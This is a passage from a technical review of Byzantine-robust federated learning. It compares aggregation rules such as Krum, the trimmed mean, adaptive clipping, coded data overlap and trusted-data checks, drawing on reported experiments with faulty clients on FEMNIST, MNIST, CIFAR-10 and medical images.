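Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay (2025) tested much larger faulty fractions in *Don't Reach for the Stars*. In one experiment, eight clients trained a small network on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, and each client had data from different writers. One to seven of the clients were faulty and sent models with added random noise, models with the sign reversed, or untrained models with random parameters, as a client with a broken data pipeline might. The study compared a new method with the plain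 average and seven other methods, including Krum and *AFA*, which leaves out updates unlike the aggregate.

| Rule | Fault | 1 of 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Noise | 86% | 85% | 75% | 59% | 68% | 25% | 31% |
| Plain average | Random models | 86% | 77% | 80% | 57% | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| Plain average | Reversed sign | 84% | 77% | 21% | 2% | 1% | 4% | 5% |
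| AFA | Noise | 87% | 87% | 87% | 54% | 53% | 16% | 25% |
| AFA | Reversed sign | 87% | 87% | 86% | 3% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Krum | Noise | 69% | 69% | 70% | 69% | 71% | 71% | 70% |
| Krum | Reversed sign | 71% | 72% | 71% | 71% | 71% | 4% | 16% |

The reversed models caused the most abrupt falls. Under AFA, accuracy dropped from 86% to 3% when the fourth client failed. Reversed models are correlated because they all point away from the honest ones. If they have the same length as the honest models, the plain average has a quarter of an honest model's length with three faulty clients and zero length with four. The plain average's accuracy fell accordingly, from 21% to about the level of guessing.

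Noise caused a slower and less regular decline. The plain average even did better with five noisy clients than with four, so small differences in these figures mean little.

Krum was equally accurate with one noisy client and with seven, although no rule has a worst-case guarantee at one half or above. A simple calculation suggests why. If each noisy model equals the honest model plus independent noise of length s, its squared distance from the honest model is s², while two noisy models are typically 2s² apart. The honest model is therefore closest to all the others, even when it is the only one left. Independent faults surround the honest model instead of forming a rival group. (Krum's accuracy was low throughout, as it was on CIFAR-10.)

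In another test, each faulty client picked one of the three faults at random every round. With four faulty clients, AFA reached 81%, far more than under any single fault. But ASMR, another robust method, fell to 0.5% with five faulty clients, though it had kept at least 59% under each fault alone.

In the second experiment, a larger network classified tissue images from five hospitals as tumour or healthy. A single faulty hospital sending a reversed or random model reduced the plain average's accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing. Under noise, accuracy was 59%. These curves show no fall because they start near the level of guessing. Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay report no accuracies for the compared methods without faulty clients, and they describe training on these data as unstable in any case, so the fault may not explain the whole loss.

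The experiment also shows that models differ in how much noise they tolerate. Noise of about 1.5% of each parameter's size destabilised the tumour classifier, while the character classifier withstood about 50%. The study chose noise levels high enough to disrupt training, 1.5% for the tumour classifier and 120.5% for the character classifier, so real broken clients may be milder than the simulated ones. Training lasted only 12 rounds, which may also have made some declines more gradual.

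Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Space*, extended the work to five datasets and nine existing methods, again with up to all but one client faulty. They report that all nine methods have severe problems once more than half of the clients are faulty. On two tasks of outlining organs in medical images, the existing methods' outlines had almost no overlap with the correct ones.

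The two papers give the same figures for the older methods where they overlap, so this is not independent confirmation of the earlier results. The claim about one half is also too general. On FEMNIST, Krum kept about 71% accuracy with five of eight clients faulty, and a peer-to-peer method in which each client chooses whose models to use stayed near 80% with seven faulty.

### One defective robot

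In *Beyond Easy Clients*, Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026) trained eight robots to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The robots averaged their control models over 60 rounds. Four trained in an empty arena, two among randomly placed obstacles and two in a fixed grid of obstacles. In one test, the researchers simulated a breakdown by having a robot in the grid move at random during training, as if a motor had failed, while it kept sending updates.

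Under the plain average, the mean success rate across five environments fell from 68.7% to 55.0%. The rate stayed at 99% in the empty arena but fell from 61% to 34% in the grid. One persistent fault among eight clients did considerable damage but did not cause a general collapse. Some of the damage may be due to missing experience, since only one working robot still trained in the grid.

The study tested no Byzantine-robust rule. Its own method, which gives more weight to clients whose training improves the shared model, reached 75.6% with the defective robot and 75.5% without it. The server relies on each client's own report of that improvement. Unlike a defective robot, a malicious client has a reason to misreport it, so this result does not carry over to sabotage.

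### Accidents can be coordinated too

A bad software release, as in the earlier example with Krum, can cause the same error in many clients at once. Suppose 20 clients have identical data and should all send 1, but a faulty release makes some of them send −1. With eight affected clients, the median is still 1, while the plain average falls to 0.2. With eleven, the median is −1 and the plain average is −0.1. The median collapses as abruptly as in the worst-case theory, even though no client is malicious.

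A server can rarely distinguish broken clients from malicious ones, because eleven identical wrong updates look the same whether they come from a faulty software release or from colluding attackers. An operator may, however, know which parts of the system a fault can affect. If clients run their own software, or if the server accepts numbers of any size, the plain average is unsafe even when every client is honest, because one memory error can ruin the model. Limiting the length of each update removes this danger, but the remaining faults can still affect many clients and persist.

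If only the data can be wrong, the choice between the plain average and a robust rule depends on A and ξ. The server cannot calculate them during normal operation because it does not know which clients are faulty. But it could estimate them in a pilot with trusted clients. It could estimate ξ by measuring how far their gradients lie from the average, and A by repeating the measurement for a client whose data have been deliberately mislabelled. If A is below ξ · n/(n − 2f) for the largest f the operator expects, the plain average is a reasonable choice. If the clients' data are alike, A will usually be far above that limit, and a robust rule reduces accuracy only slightly.

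The possible losses are unequal when the operator is unsure. In the MNIST experiment, the plain average was never more than about 11 points behind the best rule, while the trimmed mean lost more than 14 points even without faults. But the faults in that experiment were bounded, and a single client with an unbounded fault can ruin the plain average.

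## What raises the threshold, and at what cost?

The proven limits on robust training rest on three assumptions: the server has only the information clients send, the honest clients' data differ by a given amount, and the server returns a single model. Under these assumptions, a better aggregation rule can bring the observed collapse point closer to the theoretical limit. To raise the limit itself, an operator usually has to change one of the assumptions, which tends to involve greater trade-offs than adopting a new rule.

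### Shortening the longest updates

Many experimenters shorten, or clip, long updates before applying a robust rule. The simplest way is to choose a fixed length C and scale every longer update down to it. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* that a rule loses its robustness guarantee when updates are clipped this way. Suppose C is 2 and all honest clients send the same vector of length 4. The honest variance is zero, so an (f, κ)-robust rule has to return exactly that vector. But clipping halves every honest update, so the rule returns a vector of length 2. The error is positive and the variance is zero, so no finite κ exists.

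In this example the output still points in the right direction, so training would only slow down. A bigger practical problem is that the best C depends on information the server doesn't have. In a test on MNIST with three faulty clients and ten honest ones, and very different data across clients, C = 2 worked well when the faulty clients reversed their updates, but the model learned nothing when their data had wrong labels.

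*Adaptive robust clipping* sets a new limit in every round. The server sorts the updates by length and shortens the k longest to the length of the next one, where

k = ⌊2f̂(n − f̂)/n⌋.

With 20 clients and f̂ = 5, k is 7, so the seven longest updates shrink to the length of the eighth longest. At most five of these eight updates can be faulty, so at least three are honest. Therefore, no update is longer than the longest honest one after clipping.

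Without clipping, a robust rule can return an update longer than any honest one. If two honest clients send (0, 1) and (1, 0) and a faulty client sends (1, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (1, 1), which is longer than either honest update. Adaptive clipping first shrinks the faulty update to length 1, and the median then also has length 1.

Clipping preserves the guarantee but weakens it slightly, adding at most 2f/(n − 2f) to κ. With five faulty clients among 20, this increase is at most 1, so the bound for the trimmed mean would rise from 4.5 to 5.5.

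In experiments, however, accuracy improved substantially. Allouah and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit, divided it equally among ten honest clients, and added one to five faulty ones, so n ranged from 11 to 15. Every rule used NNM. The table is based on each run's best accuracy during training and shows the lowest across five kinds of fault.

| Faulty clients | Faulty fraction | Without clipping | With adaptive clipping |
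|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | About 15% | Over 85% |
| 2 | 16.7% | About 15% | Over 85% |
| 3 | 23.1% | About 15% | About 70% (trimmed mean) |

Allouah and colleagues conclude that clipping raises the breakdown point from one faulty client to three. Without clipping, the aggregation rules failed with fewer faulty clients in this experiment than in the earlier one with one digit per client, but the earlier experiment used a simpler model, and its faulty clients only reversed their updates.

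When the data differed less between clients, clipping made little difference with up to three faulty clients. With seven faulty clients among 17, it raised the lowest accuracy from below 40% to above 80%. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, clipping helped even with a single faulty client among 17. Training without faulty clients reached 70% accuracy in that setting.

| Rule, with NNM | Without clipping | With adaptive clipping |
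|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| MultiKrum | 40.5% | 59.9% |
| Geometric median | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 13.7% | 62.7% |

This evidence is stronger than usual because in every round the experimenters adjusted the size of two of the five faults to do the most damage to the rule under test.

The theory is less convincing. Allouah and colleagues claim that clipping raises the breakdown point of training from 1/(2 + B²) to one half if the honest gradients at the starting model are bounded. This doesn't contradict the lower limit, because the proof of that limit needs best models that lie arbitrarily far apart, which makes the gradients at the start arbitrarily large. But the new guarantee is very weak. In the proof, the step sizes add up to a fixed total however long training lasts, so the honest gradient stays below some value ρ in every round. Above the old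 limit, the theorem's bound on the squared gradient is at least 320ρ², so a server that never changed the starting model would also meet it.

Below the old limit, the theorem improves on the earlier lower bound only if the fraction of faulty clients is extremely close to the limit. For B² = 2, getting that close requires more than 1,440 clients. The experiments had fewer than 20, so the theorem doesn't explain the measured gains.

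Clipping adds almost no computation, since sorting lengths takes much less than NNM, but it needs a reasonable starting model. In the experiments, multiplying the starting parameters by five eliminated the gain of about 70 percentage points, although training without faulty clients did just as badly. Clipping also shortens honest updates, up to seven per round with f̂ = 5 and 20 clients, even if no client is faulty. A clinic with unusual patients may have its update shortened every round.

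### Ignoring distant updates

Under centred clipping, a distant update keeps pulling on the result, however far away it is. The *truncated-quadratic* rule in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* gives such an update no pull at all. The server starts from a centre v and repeats the step

v_new = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v), summing only over updates with ‖xᵢ − v‖ ≤ τ.

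The name comes from the loss this procedure reduces, which grows with the square of the distance up to τ and then stays constant.

The paper proves the same upper bound on κ for the new rule and for centred clipping, so the guarantees give no reason to prefer the new rule. The paper also argues that centred clipping has a bias that increases with heterogeneity and the faulty fraction and accumulates over the rounds, but as explained earlier, every rule has an error of that size in some case.

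In one experiment, 20 clients trained on MNIST with half of the data sorted by digit, and seven clients were faulty. The middle column gives the results for a rule based on the Huber loss, which the paper shows to be equivalent to centred clipping.

| Fault | Truncated-quadratic | Huber | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged, reversed updates | 96% | 81% | 58% |
| Flipped bits | 95% | 10% | 84% |
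| Wrong labels | 97% | 87% | 93% |
| Random noise | 97% | 97% | 94% |
| Copies of an honest update | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Small shared bias | 92% | 94% | 92% |

The last two faults produce short updates that look like ordinary noise, and the Huber rule was two to three points better on them. The experimenters enlarged the first fault beyond its usual size to make the faulty updates longer than the honest ones. This favours a rule that discards distant updates, so the improvement on that row is weak evidence about subtler faults.

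Still, the new rule's accuracy never collapsed in the table, which matters to an operator who doesn't know what fault to expect. With six faulty clients and 70% of the data sorted, its lowest accuracy was 92%, while each of the six other rules fell to about 10% under at least one fault. On CIFAR-10, with four faulty clients among 25, its lowest accuracy was 68%, compared with 53% for the next best rule.

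τ is hard to choose because the ideal radius depends on the honest updates, as it does for centred clipping. In practice, the server estimates the honest updates' average and variance from the median of each entry and the *median absolute deviation*, which is the median distance from that median. These estimates worked about as well as the true values on MNIST.

They could fail for rare data. In the rare-disease example, eight of ten hospitals send zero for the parameter θ, so the median absolute deviation of θ is zero and θ adds nothing to τ. An honest hospital that treats the disease may then fall outside the radius because of θ alone. Since the rule accepts or rejects whole updates, the hospital would also lose its influence on every other parameter.

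### Giving clients overlapping data

If differences between clients' data lower the limit, making the data more alike should raise it. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Li, Xiao and Skoglund, 2025) does this by giving the same data to several clients. The server divides the dataset into M parts and gives r of them to each client. Each client computes a gradient for each of its parts, divides each gradient by the number of clients that hold that part, and sends the sum. The server then applies an ordinary robust rule to the sums.

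In the MNIST experiment, the data was split into 100 parts, each with images of a single digit, and shared among 100 clients. Without overlap, each client would have held one part and therefore one digit. With ten random parts, a client has 6.7 different digits on average, and the variance of the honest updates falls to roughly one eleventh of its value without overlap. If every client held the whole dataset, all honest updates would be identical, and the only remaining limit on the threshold would be one half.

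Li and colleagues prove that training converges if the aggregation rule is accurate enough for the amount of overlap. The next table applies their condition to the trimmed mean with 100 clients, assuming each part goes to about the same number of clients.

| Share of the data each client holds | Work per client, compared with no overlap | Guarantee holds below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5.4% faulty |
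| 10% | 10 times | 6.3% |
| 50% | 50 times | 14.6% |
| 75% | 75 times | 27.6% |
| 90% | 90 times | 40.2% |
| 100% | 100 times | 50% |

The guaranteed limit barely rises until each client holds a large part of the dataset. The experimental results were much better than this guarantee. With 20% of clients faulty and ten parts per client, the coded method did best of the methods Li and colleagues compared on MNIST. When each part held a single digit, the coordinate-wise median without overlap did worse than the plain average. Overlap with plain averaging did worse than overlap with the median, so the extra data alone don't explain the result.

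However, the faulty clients only reversed their updates, and a method that makes honest updates similar should do well against faulty ones that are so different. Giving the faulty clients a shared bias within the normal spread of honest updates would be a more informative test. The proof also assumes that a new random set of clients is faulty in every round. Li and colleagues call this the strongest case because a server could learn to recognise clients that are always faulty, but their server doesn't try to, and persistent errors can add up in ways that changing ones don't.

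Older coding methods use the overlap between clients' data to find and remove every faulty update, which requires more copies of each record than the new method does. In a regression test with 1,000 records and 100 clients, 10% of them faulty, an older method would have needed 110 records per client. The new method came close to the fault-free result with 40 records per client.

For most federated systems, the main obstacle to overlap is the need to share data between clients, rather than the extra computation. Hospitals, for example, often use federated learning because they aren't allowed to copy their records to one another. Overlap suits a company that distributes its own data across unreliable machines, which is the setting Li and colleagues describe.

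### Checking updates against trusted data

The limit of one half comes from a tie, as in the earlier example where the server could not tell whether the honest client's best model was at 0 or at 2.5. A few reliable records can break this tie. If they clearly fit 0 better than 2.5, the server can reject the other client, and could reject a hundred more like it. This is why methods that use trusted data, such as Jiang and colleagues' method, can work beyond one half without contradicting the proof.

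In *FLTrust*, an early method of this kind, the server computes its own update from a small clean dataset and compares every client's update with it. The server gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction, and rescales the updates so that a long one can't dominate.

Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, have the server measure the loss of each client's model on the trusted data instead of comparing directions. The server uses a standard clustering method to divide the models into low-loss and high-loss groups, then averages the low-loss models. It needs no f̂, and one honest client is enough in principle.

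In a simplified version, the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss on its trusted data. Suppose this loss is within δ of the true loss for every model. The chosen model does at least as well on the trusted data as the best honest model, so its true loss is at most 2δ higher than that model's. With δ = 0.05, the faulty clients can raise the loss by at most 0.1 in that round, whether they make up 10% or 90% of all clients.

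More trusted data make δ smaller. Kritharakis and colleagues state that δ shrinks in proportion to the number of records. But sampling error normally shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving δ would take about four times as many records.

Averaging the whole low group uses more of the honest data but weakens this protection. Suppose two honest models each have a loss of 0.3, seven faulty ones each have a loss of 2.4, and a memory error has given the tenth a loss of 1,000. The clustering starts from the lowest and highest losses, so it puts the first nine models in the low group, and seven of those nine are faulty. Capping very high losses would probably prevent this.

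Kritharakis and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed the plain average, the trimmed mean, the median, Krum and MultiKrum on three image datasets with ten clients. The faults were wrong labels, reversed updates and added noise, and the faulty clients did not coordinate. All of these faults tend to raise a model's loss, which the method uses to identify faulty clients. A backdoor could leave the loss on clean data almost unchanged, in which case the server would not put that model in the high-loss group.

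The method also assumes that clients' data are IID or nearly so. If the trusted records come from adults, a good model from a children's hospital may have a high loss on them, and the server would discard it in every round. Using trusted data replaces the assumption that most clients are honest with the assumption that the server's sample is representative.

Someone also has to collect, label and protect the server's data, and the server must test every client's model in every round. If the server has enough good data to train an accurate model alone, it can ignore the clients and tolerate any number of faulty ones. Tests of these methods should therefore include a comparison with a model trained only on the server's data, to show what the clients contribute.

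### Keeping more than one model

The server also doesn't have to choose between the two clients if it may give two answers, because a list containing both 0 and 2.5 is certain to include the honest client's best model. *LiD-FL*, a method presented at AAAI 2025, applies this idea, known as *list-decodable learning*, to federated learning. The server keeps several candidate models, and the aim is for at least one to be good even when most clients are faulty.

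The list has to grow as the honest share shrinks. If a fifth of the clients are honest, the faulty ones could form four more groups of the same size, each as consistent as the honest group, so the list may need five models. The server has to store and train all of them, and somebody still has to choose one. A vote among the clients doesn't help when most of them are faulty. A trusted dataset would help, and it should need fewer records to compare five finished models than to check every update throughout training.

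With *personalised* models, each client chooses for itself, using its own records as the trusted data. If hospitals 9 and 10 in the rare-disease example each keep their own value of θ, the honest one has the right value for its patients, and the faulty one harms only itself. But the eight hospitals that never see the disease gain nothing, because they have no records to check either value against.

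Results for personalised models can look better than they are. In the handwriting experiment, the peer-to-peer method stayed accurate with seven of eight clients faulty, but the one honest client had no honest partner, so its accuracy probably owed little to cooperation. The right comparison is with a client that trains alone, because faulty clients cannot harm it.

Personalisation also increases communication. If eight clients all send their models to one another, each round takes 56 transfers, compared with 16 through a server. Clients with few records have the most to gain from federated learning, but they are also the least able to tell a good partner from a faulty one.
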